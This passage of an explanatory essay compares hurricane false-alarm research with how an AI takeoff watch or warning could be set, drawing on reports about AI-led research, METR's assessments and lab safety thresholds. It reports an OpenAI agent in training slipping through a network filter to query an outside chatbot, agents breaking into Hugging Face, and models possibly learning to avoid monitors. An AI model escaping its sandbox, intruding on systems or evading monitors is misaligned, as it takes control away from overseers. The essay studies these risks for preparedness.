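Only the 3% in the last row fit the fable of the boy who cried wolf. But Fran was the stronger storm, so more people had reason to leave, and nobody knows how many would have left if Bertha had never threatened.

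The researchers also asked whether people would leave for another hurricane. About a third said yes, 48% said it depended and 21% said no. Of those who said no, 81% had stayed for both storms. A few complained that "government leaders cried wolf too often", but most gave other reasons, usually that their home was safe.

The false alarms may have reduced residents' trust in officials. Only 6–8% of residents named the governor's office as their most reliable source of information, compared with 15–18% for the Weather Channel. Dow concluded that officials had lost a good deal of credibility, but the researchers interviewed people only after Fran, so they couldn't compare the ratings with what people had thought before the false alarms.

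### Tornado deaths and salted roads

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied deaths and injuries rather than people's accounts of what they did. They compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). After controlling for other differences, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the local ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%.

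This is the strongest evidence that false alarms do harm, because it measures the harm directly. But it doesn't show what the victims were thinking, and places with many false alarms could also be more dangerous in some way the statistics didn't capture.

An experiment avoids that problem. In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, people decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads bare brought a large penalty if they froze. The participants saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice, and the researchers varied how often the advice to salt was a false alarm. When false alarms were common, people followed the advice less and made worse decisions, but slightly reducing false alarms didn't significantly improve compliance or decisions. The experiment had 354 participants and the effect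 was moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

Researchers are still studying how false alarms affect people's responses to later alerts. Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who worked on a more recent experiment, says in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that a lot of research "hints toward" people becoming more reluctant to respond after too many false alarms.

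### Why the studies disagree

Dow and Cutter's hurricane survey could easily have missed an effect of five percentage points, because with 271 people, any percentage has a margin of error of about six points either way. But a drop of that size could cause many deaths. Suppose 70% of people take shelter from a tornado, and those who don't are ten times as likely to die. If false alarms cut the share who take shelter to 65%, deaths rise by 12%, which matches the low end of Simmons and Sutter's estimate.

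People also have much more time to check a hurricane warning than a tornado warning. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports that by 2004 tornado warnings came an average of 13 minutes ahead. Someone with 13 minutes has little to go on except the siren and their memory of earlier sirens. The residents of Hilton Head had days to watch the forecast, look at the traffic and talk to their neighbours, so the last false alarm was a small part of what they knew. Participants in the simulated road-salting task had even less to go on than people facing a tornado, and they went through many false alarms in quick succession, while South Carolina had two that year.

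Surveys also depend on people knowing why they acted. A resident who has stayed home safely through two evacuations may say they stay because their house is strong, without realising that the false alarms convinced them of it.

People's responses to real disasters are hard to interpret. LeClerc notes that when Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf coast in 2008, 40% of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders, even though officials warned of "certain death". Ike threatened the same part of Texas as Rita, whose evacuation three years earlier had been deadly. But many people ignore evacuation orders in places without that history, so we can't tell from the 40% figure how much Rita affected the response to Ike.

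On balance, false alarms probably do reduce compliance with hurricane warnings, but only slightly at the rates people have experienced. The effect could be larger if forecasters warned much more often.

### Should forecasters warn less often?

The cost-loss rule assumes that everyone obeys a warning. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, asked what happens if not everyone does.

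They first defend the boy who cried wolf. Suppose a response costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The boy should then shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and as many as 90% of his shouts could be false alarms. The villagers stopped responding when his false alarm rate was about 67%. Officials who want to evacuate before nine in ten hurricanes have to accept a false alarm rate of at least 76%.

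Roulston and Smith then let the share of people who comply, q, depend on how often the warnings are wrong. With C as the cost of acting, L as the loss and p as the chance of a strike, the expected cost after a warning is:

qC + (1 − q)pL

A higher threshold misses more strikes, but it also produces fewer false alarms, so more people obey each warning. The best threshold is therefore higher than C ÷ L.

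In an invented example, 100 storms threaten a town. Sixty of them have a 10% chance of striking, 30 have a 30% chance and 10 have a 60% chance, so 21 strike. Acting costs 10 and prevents a loss of 150, as in the earlier examples. The compliance rates are assumptions.

| Warn if the chance is at least | Warnings | False alarms | Strikes without a warning | Share who comply | Total cost if everyone complied | Total cost at that compliance |
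|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 79 | 0 | 40% | 1,000 | 2,290 |
| 30% | 40 | 25 | 6 | 70% | 1,300 | 1,855 |
| 60% | 10 | 4 | 15 | 85% | 2,350 | 2,470 |

If everyone obeyed the warnings, the town should warn at 10%. With the assumed compliance, it does better to wait for 30%, even though six hurricanes then arrive without a warning. A threshold of 60% is too high, because most of the damage then comes from hurricanes the town didn't warn about.

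The result depends on how steeply compliance falls. If more than about 60% of people, instead of 40%, still obeyed the frequent warnings, the 10% threshold would be cheapest again.

Roulston and Smith describe that fall with a single number, λ:

q = (warning threshold)^λ

If λ is zero, everyone always complies. Suppose that λ is 0.2 and that acting costs 1% of the loss. Only 40% of people comply if forecasters warn at a 1% probability, as the simple rule recommends, but 79% comply if they warn at 30%. When confident forecasts are common, a 30% threshold is close to the best and cuts the average cost by more than half. In a simpler version of the model, where compliance equals the threshold and acting costs very little, the best threshold is 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office was using for its early warnings of severe weather.

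Hurricane forecasters couldn't use a threshold as high as 58%. In the 2004–06 alerts, the chance of hurricane winds initially averaged below 45% even in places that later had them, so most of those places would have had no warning until much later. Roulston and Smith found the same limit in their model. When confident forecasts are very rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certainty, which forecasters can seldom offer.

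They also acknowledge that nobody knows the value of λ, or even whether compliance follows a curve like this. People copy their neighbours, and they may remember recent false alarms better than old ones. If they do, the best threshold would change from year to year. The South Carolina survey suggests that λ is small for hurricanes, so NHC's low thresholds still look right.

### Giving a probability or a reason

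Roulston and Smith prefer that forecasters publish probabilities and let people set their own thresholds for acting. A forecaster who issues only a yes-or-no warning has to guess what a false alarm costs people and how many false alarms they will tolerate.

LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment supports this. Participants who also saw the probability of freezing followed the advice more and made better decisions than those who didn't. Showing the probability helped more than slightly reducing false alarms. It also changes what a false alarm means, because a forecast of a 30% chance of frost isn't necessarily wrong if the night stays mild.

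In another experiment, *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared giving people recommendations with giving them probabilities, and found little evidence that explaining a recommendation could substitute for stating the probability. The paper also cites earlier research in which people made better decisions with probabilities but still fell well short of the best possible results.

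Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, is more hopeful about explanations given after the event. She writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning. She distinguishes one false alarm from many, and notes that warnings become less effective over time for hazards with a high false alarm ratio. Her briefing note summarises other research and reports no new test, so the experiments should probably count for more.

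Including probabilities in hurricane warnings could lead some residents to stay. A typical place under a new warning in 2004–06 had a 17% chance of hurricane winds, and some people might not leave if they heard that number. LeClerc notes that people sometimes treat very small probabilities as zero. The experiment on salting imaginary roads did not test whether people would leave home for a 17% chance.

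It would make sense to give the probability with the reason to act on it. A county could say that the chance of hurricane winds is about one in six, that the surge would be deadly if they came, and that most places under the order will be spared. If the storm then misses, residents will already have been told that it probably would.

### False alarms and near misses

Bertha and Fran were only partly false alarms, because both hurricanes struck the next state and their winds damaged South Carolina. Residents could see on television what they had escaped, which may be why so few of them blamed the forecasters. The study is therefore a poor guide to how people would react if a predicted storm never formed.

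While a false alarm may make people trust forecasters less, a near miss may make them more confident that their house is safe. Someone who stayed home under a hurricane warning and got gusts of 50 mph could believe that the house had survived a hurricane, when it had only been through the edge of one. Among South Carolina residents who planned to stay next time, the most common reason given was that their home was safe, and some of them may have concluded this from Bertha and Fran.

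After a false alarm, officials have to explain why the warning was reasonable. After a near miss, they should also tell people how strong the wind was in their own town, how much stronger it was where the storm came ashore, and how high the water would have been if the track had shifted 50 miles.

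## What evidence could trigger an AI takeoff alert

Hurricane forecasters can watch a storm from space and fly aircraft into it, but AI research happens mostly inside a few companies, and outsiders see only what those companies publish or agree to show them. By late 2026, an alert could still draw on a good deal of evidence, including an outside estimate that one leading company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. None of this evidence met the standard of NHC's forecasts, which rest on independent observations, a public record of errors and well-calibrated probabilities.

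### Three things an alert could be about

An alert could be about AI doing most AI research. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has a milestone for this called the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

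An alert could also warn that measured progress is speeding up, whatever the cause, or that people are losing control. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes the time when humans are effectively out of the loop in AI research from the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

*AI 2027* described a takeoff that went from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a single year, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) explain in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. If "takeoff" more broadly means AI sharply speeding up its own development, it could begin well before AI does all the coding.

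These events needn't happen together. A company could automate most of its research without speeding up progress much, because it has too few computers to run the experiments. People could lose control of AI early, late or not at all. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that if AI fully took over its own improvement, rare cases of bad behaviour could become more frequent and less understood until people lost control.

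An alert that didn't specify which of these it referred to would repeat the problem during Hurricane Sandy, when the rules tied warnings to the storm's classification but people needed to know about the wind.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It published the figure that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

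*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. AI "leads" when it does most of a task from a general instruction and a human only supervises. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

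An increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to be only a grading error, but the 26% figure itself is less certain because Claude graded Claude, and nobody outside Anthropic has published a replication with human graders. The share also doesn't show whether AI has taken over the work that matters most, such as choosing which experiment to run next. Anthropic tested that separately at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

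### How fast progress is going

The most important evidence came on 5 November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Part of the evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

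| Estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's version of the index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or method, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. A value of 1.1 would leave little acceleration to explain. Anthropic may also have progressed slowly for a time before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

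Outsiders who looked only at released models could reasonably have missed a lasting change in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that those models are consistent with one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models make that explanation much harder to believe. Access to unreleased models is the nearest equivalent to a hurricane reconnaissance flight.

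METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October. If the pace has doubled, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Lifland and colleagues put that multiple at 1.7.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reported no significant speed-up in the lab's own AI progress. According to the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. However, on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in its growing capabilities, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

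Both statements could be true. AI may have become more useful between October and late November, or it may have been making up for problems that were getting harder, keeping the pace level. We can't tell which from an interview. An alert based on executives' statements would have changed within two months without any new published measurement.

Public tests are also becoming less informative. The Next Web reported that by June 2026, the length of task that AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months, whereas it had previously doubled every seven months. That raises yearly growth from about threefold to about eightfold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure as they grow. Hurricane forecasters, by contrast, can usually measure a storm better as it nears land.

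### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies publish safety frameworks that name the abilities at which they would need stronger precautions, and some of these thresholds could double as triggers for an alert. Anthropic's current one, in force since July 2026, has two conditions, which Cotra (2026) sets out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
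- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. The case is close because METR's estimate of the increase in pace is almost exactly the required factor of two, and the part of the increase due to AI is below two.

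Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much wording matters when an estimate is close to a threshold. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. NHC, by comparison, publishes a storm's wind speed even when the storm, at 73 mph, falls just short of being a hurricane.

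Other companies have set different thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 had a level for AI that had substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates, but gave no number. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set its highest level at either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose pace of progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's threshold for pace but fall far short of OpenAI's. A test that requires several months of fivefold progress would confirm a takeoff long after it began, so it could not serve as a watch.

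### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure that every company could report. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing models by how well they predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. For each word or piece of a word in a test text, the model gives a probability, p, to the one that actually comes next. Then:

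loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right word a 10% chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. Companies would agree on limits, and each would promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve. He wants to work on shared measures, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he argues that a limit on loss would have three drawbacks. It would miss much of what makes models capable, because loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches them to solve problems and write code. Companies could easily game it. It would also push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

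Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of the gap using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier. Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed for the leading companies, but if it held for them, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

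Perplexity is more promising as an observation than as a limit. A company can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, and Kaplan says loss can help forecast how strong a model will be at that point. Publishing it regularly could therefore give outsiders some notice of an unusually strong model. But they couldn't tell from a sudden improvement whether AI had caused it, so perplexity alone can't identify a takeoff.

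### Whether bottlenecks would prevent a rapid takeoff

AI can speed up researchers without giving them more computers. A researcher who has ten ideas a day instead of one still has to test them, and the tests may have to wait for the same chips. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, adds that researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work.

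Cotra estimates how much these limits matter with a simple model in which progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. Suppose each contributed one unit a year in the past. To double the total from two units to four while computing power grows as before, methods must contribute three units, which means improving three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, and computing power grows no faster, tripling the rate of improvement takes 3² = 9 times as much labour.

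| Overall pace | Required improvement in methods | Required speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 10 times | 19 times | 361 times |

Diminishing returns would raise these figures, and Cotra's own rough estimate for today is 10. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is weak evidence because they voted with emoji, but it is consistent with the company's overall progress having doubled.

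On these assumptions, bottlenecks make a takeoff much slower than the growth in AI labour suggests, but they don't stop it. They would stop it only under a stricter assumption, that extra labour is nearly useless without extra experiments. Progress would then level off at the rate the computers allow, however many AI researchers a company ran. Kwa, also of METR, argues that a company writing eight times as much code may not be doing research nearly that much faster, because much of the extra code may be for less valuable ideas. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree. Google DeepMind's October result also fits the sceptical view, since AI wrote most of its code but its progress did not measurably speed up.

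The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI could make better use of the same computers, by choosing better experiments or learning as much from smaller ones. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would rule out further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the evidence. If, a year from now, staff report a 50-fold speed-up and the overall pace is still only double, the bottleneck argument will look much stronger.

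### How far the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts regularly, so anyone can follow how they change.

| Date in 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April | Kokotajlo's median for AI that fully automates coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August | Forecasts get slightly shorter; he gives a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
| November | All the forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |

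The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported the April change. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better models and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, they made by far the largest of the three revisions, mainly because of METR's report. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously had the shortest timelines in the group. If his expected date moved from the end of 2028 to the middle of 2027, the time remaining fell from about 26 months to 8, which is proportionally like a hurricane's expected arrival moving from 72 hours away to 22.

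The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in November.

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, even by a large amount. But a speed-up as large as METR's figures implied had less than a 4% chance under even the group's most aggressive model. Suppose someone was 90% sure of that model in August and thought a better one would have implied a 40% chance of the same result. By November, that person should have been only 47% sure of the original model. The group came to a similar view and began looking for errors in the model.

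The earlier errors went the other way. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* and found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Their forecasts have been both too fast and too slow within two years, so an error of a year or more in either direction seems quite possible now.

Their November methods give dates that differ by about that much. The full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending the trend in Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because most of these methods depend on data from one company and could all be wrong in the same way. For the same reason, METR's report and the forecasts that followed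 it shouldn't count as separate evidence for an alert. Mowshowitz, who had expected an acceleration, still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%.

### What outsiders can check

METR's reviews of Anthropic show the value and limits of outside checking. In May, METR (2026) found that a company survey about automated research was too small and too poorly framed to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

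The October review dealt with loss of control. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capability rather than the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious weakness in any alert about loss of control, because limited capability stops being a reason for reassurance as the models improve.

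The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. For the November assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they used internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They saw much more, but the public could check less of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster.

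Anthropic's figures on its own monitoring have a similar gap. IT之家 reported that in August 2026, Anthropic's live safety system blocked about one in 47,000 actions by its AI agents. Another system flags about 100,000 conversation records a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. A rise in blocked actions would be worth knowing about, but the number would fall if a model learned to avoid the monitors.

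The table compares the main signals with the standard for hurricane forecasts.

| Signal | Independent observation | Public error record | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads | No; the company's own model grades it | None | Not a probability |
| METR's estimate of the pace | Partly; outsiders analyse company data | None yet for this measure | Untested |
| Anthropic's safety threshold | Partly; METR reviews the company's judgement | None | Not a probability |
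| Perplexity | No; companies report their own | Past values, but no forecasts to check | Not a probability |
| AI Futures Project's forecasts | Yes, but they rely heavily on company data | Yes, with large errors both ways | Too few results to tell |

NHC can show that its two-day formation forecasts are well calibrated because it makes many of them. A takeoff may happen only once, so nobody can build a track record of predicting takeoffs. Forecasters could build one on smaller questions, such as how a company's next model will score or what share of research will be AI-led by spring. Anthropic has already shown METR its forecasts of a future model's results. If it published them after the model came out, outsiders could begin to measure the errors.

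### The "no fire alarm" argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no signal would make it socially acceptable to be alarmed about AI. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. When people were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

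Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm matters less as evidence of fire than as a signal that makes it socially acceptable to leave. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish walking out. He expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs but no such alarm, because experts would go on disagreeing about what each advance meant. Even those closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. Three years before he oversaw the first nuclear chain reaction in uranium, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that it was impossible.

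Katja Grace, another AI researcher, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that this argument overstates the importance of alarms. People often ignore real alarms, and groups can overcome shared inaction without one as evidence builds up and people discuss it openly.

Hurricanes suggest another reply. A mayor needs more than the look of the sky to justify evacuating a city, and can point to a warning from a government office. This is why James Franklin thought in 2010 that earlier warnings would help local officials. People could set up something similar for AI by agreeing in advance who would issue an alert and on what evidence. Yudkowsky's argument still has force against such an office, because it would start with no record, while NHC earned its authority over many storms.

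The response to METR's report offers evidence for both sides. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months, and Mowshowitz asked why anyone had needed METR to confirm it before believing them. People seem to have been waiting for someone else to raise the alarm. But the AI Futures Project changed its forecast within five days of the report, so a measurement from a trusted observer did change the views of at least some people who were already watching.

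## When to issue an AI takeoff watch or warning

An alert about an AI takeoff should come early enough for people to finish responding. Officials can time it by counting back from the takeoff, as hurricane planners count back from the arrival of the winds. But responses range from stopping a program, which takes seconds, to agreeing on international rules, which takes a year or more, so no single alert date suits them all.

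### How long the responses take

The fastest response is to switch a model off. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It covers all the company's research jobs that run a model, and OpenAI built it to stop their output even if the system itself goes down.

Reaching the decision can take much longer. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in its network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A cautious planner would allow hours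 for this response until OpenAI shows that the whole process, from alert to shutdown, is as fast as the shutdown itself. Experts also doubt that a switch would be enough to stop a large model, because the model may run in data centres around the world that its developer doesn't fully control.

A useful pause takes longer, because the company needs time to improve its safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its AI development for two weeks (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). After the September incident, it paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, Stan reported. To resume, it had to be "confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and resume, but several competing companies would need extra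 time to agree on a joint pause, and nobody has measured how much.

Passing a law takes months at best. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act dates from September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act from December 2025, according to the references in Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Both bills were introduced in legislative sessions that began around the start of 2025, so neither took more than about a year to become law. Chan and colleagues add that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify what companies must report. A government that wanted this information would need another law.

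Governments don't always act faster in an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act that month, but it had not become law by late September. On 18 September, California's governor signed an executive order that told officials to work towards a kill switch, which didn't yet exist.

International rules take longer still. On 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Countries could easily take longer than he asked. Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish.

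### Counting back from an uncertain date

In an invented example, forecasters put the median date for a takeoff 12 months away, so it is as likely to come before then as after. Their typical error is a factor of two, which means that about two-thirds of the time the takeoff comes between 6 and 24 months from now. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve (a log-normal distribution), then:

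chance of finishing late = Φ(ln(response time ÷ median time) ÷ ln(error factor))

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the middle. For a six-month response, that number is ln(6 ÷ 12) ÷ ln(2) = −1, and 16% of the curve lies below it.

| Length of a response that starts now | Chance of finishing late, typical error a factor of 2 | Chance of finishing late, typical error a factor of 1.4 |
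|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |
| 3 months | 2% | Less than 0.1% |
| 6 months | 16% | 2% |
| 9 months | 34% | 20% |
| 12 months | 50% | 50% |
| 24 months | 84% | 98% |

Better forecasting makes a big difference to the six-month response, but for a two-year response it mostly confirms that work started too late. It makes no difference to a 12-month response like the one Guterres asked for, which would have even odds of finishing in time under either assumption. The only ways to improve those odds are to start sooner, work faster or delay the takeoff.

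NHC's "earliest reasonable" arrival time leaves a 10% chance that the storm arrives sooner. The equivalent for an AI takeoff is 4.9 months away with the larger error and 7.8 months away with the smaller one. With the larger error, a planner who accepts a 10% chance of being late can wait four months before starting a two-week response, but should have started a six-month response a month ago and a 12-month response seven months ago.

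Planners should probably count an AI alert's lead time back from a point before the takeoff is complete, just as hurricane planners count back from the first dangerous winds instead of from landfall. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the point when progress becomes too fast for people to respond in time. Chan and colleagues estimate how quickly that could happen from r, a measure of whether AI research labour grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

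If the pace of progress rose by the same percentage every month, the first six months would bring nine months of progress at the old rate, and months 13 to 18 would bring three and a half years of it. A six-month safety review that started a year late would therefore have to cover more than four times as much change as one that started on time.

### A watch for cheap steps, a warning for costly ones

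Nobody issues AI takeoff watches or warnings, and the rules suggested here are inferred from hurricane practice. The AI proposals described later in this section borrow from other fields, such as terrorism alerts and bank supervision.

An AI takeoff watch would trigger steps that waste little if no takeoff follows. Many of the measures Chan and colleagues recommend would fit, including reporting the pace of research to governments, writing emergency plans, running war games, and developing ways to pause particular research jobs. Legislators could also draft a law in advance, and companies could practise stopping their models. Even these steps take resources. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring requires 20% extra computing during development.

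A warning would trigger the expensive steps. Companies might stop expanding their automated research, accept a limit on how quickly their models could become more capable, or move the work to networks with no outside connection. Chan and colleagues say that governments have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, but they don't separate the measures for a watch from those for a warning.

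The 2008 proposal for hurricane alerts used a 10% threshold for both watches and warnings, but a longer period for watches. An AI version could issue a watch when the chance of a takeoff within 12 months reaches 10%, and a warning when the chance within three months reaches 10%. The table gives the corresponding median forecasts, assuming that the typical error is a factor of two and that each alert ends when the chance falls below 5%.

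| Alert | Issue when the median is this close | Drop when the median is further away than this |
|---|---|---|
| Watch (12-month period) | 29 months | 38 months |
| Warning (3-month period) | 7 months | 9 months |

The hurricane proposal cancelled alerts when the probability fell to 1%. Under that rule, an AI takeoff watch would stay in force until the median forecast for takeoff was five years away, and few people would keep preparing for that long. A 5% threshold would still allow small revisions to the forecast without cancelling the watch. The watch could also expire every three months unless its issuer renewed it and published the reasons.

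By this rule, recent forecasts would justify a watch, since the AI Futures Project's date of 2027 and Sentinel's of about 2028 are both less than 29 months away. They lead to different answers about a warning, because a median in mid-2027 is right at the seven-month threshold and one in 2028 is well outside it. The two groups are forecasting different milestones, and the factor-of-two error is an assumption, but either forecast alone would justify a watch.

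Since 2017, NHC has been able to issue warnings for storms that haven't formed yet. An office issuing AI takeoff alerts would need the same freedom, because experts could argue for months over whether a particular speed-up counted as a takeoff. Waiting for them to agree would repeat the mistake of NHC's old policy, under which it couldn't issue a warning until a storm had formed. The office should instead decide based on how likely the harm is and how long the responses take.

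### If-then commitments

The best-known proposal for acting on AI warning signs is the if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) defines it as a developer's promise to have certain protections in place if an AI model has a certain ability, and to delay the model if those protections aren't ready. Karnofsky calls the ability a tripwire. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The developer would then have to keep users from getting that advice and keep terrorists from stealing the model.

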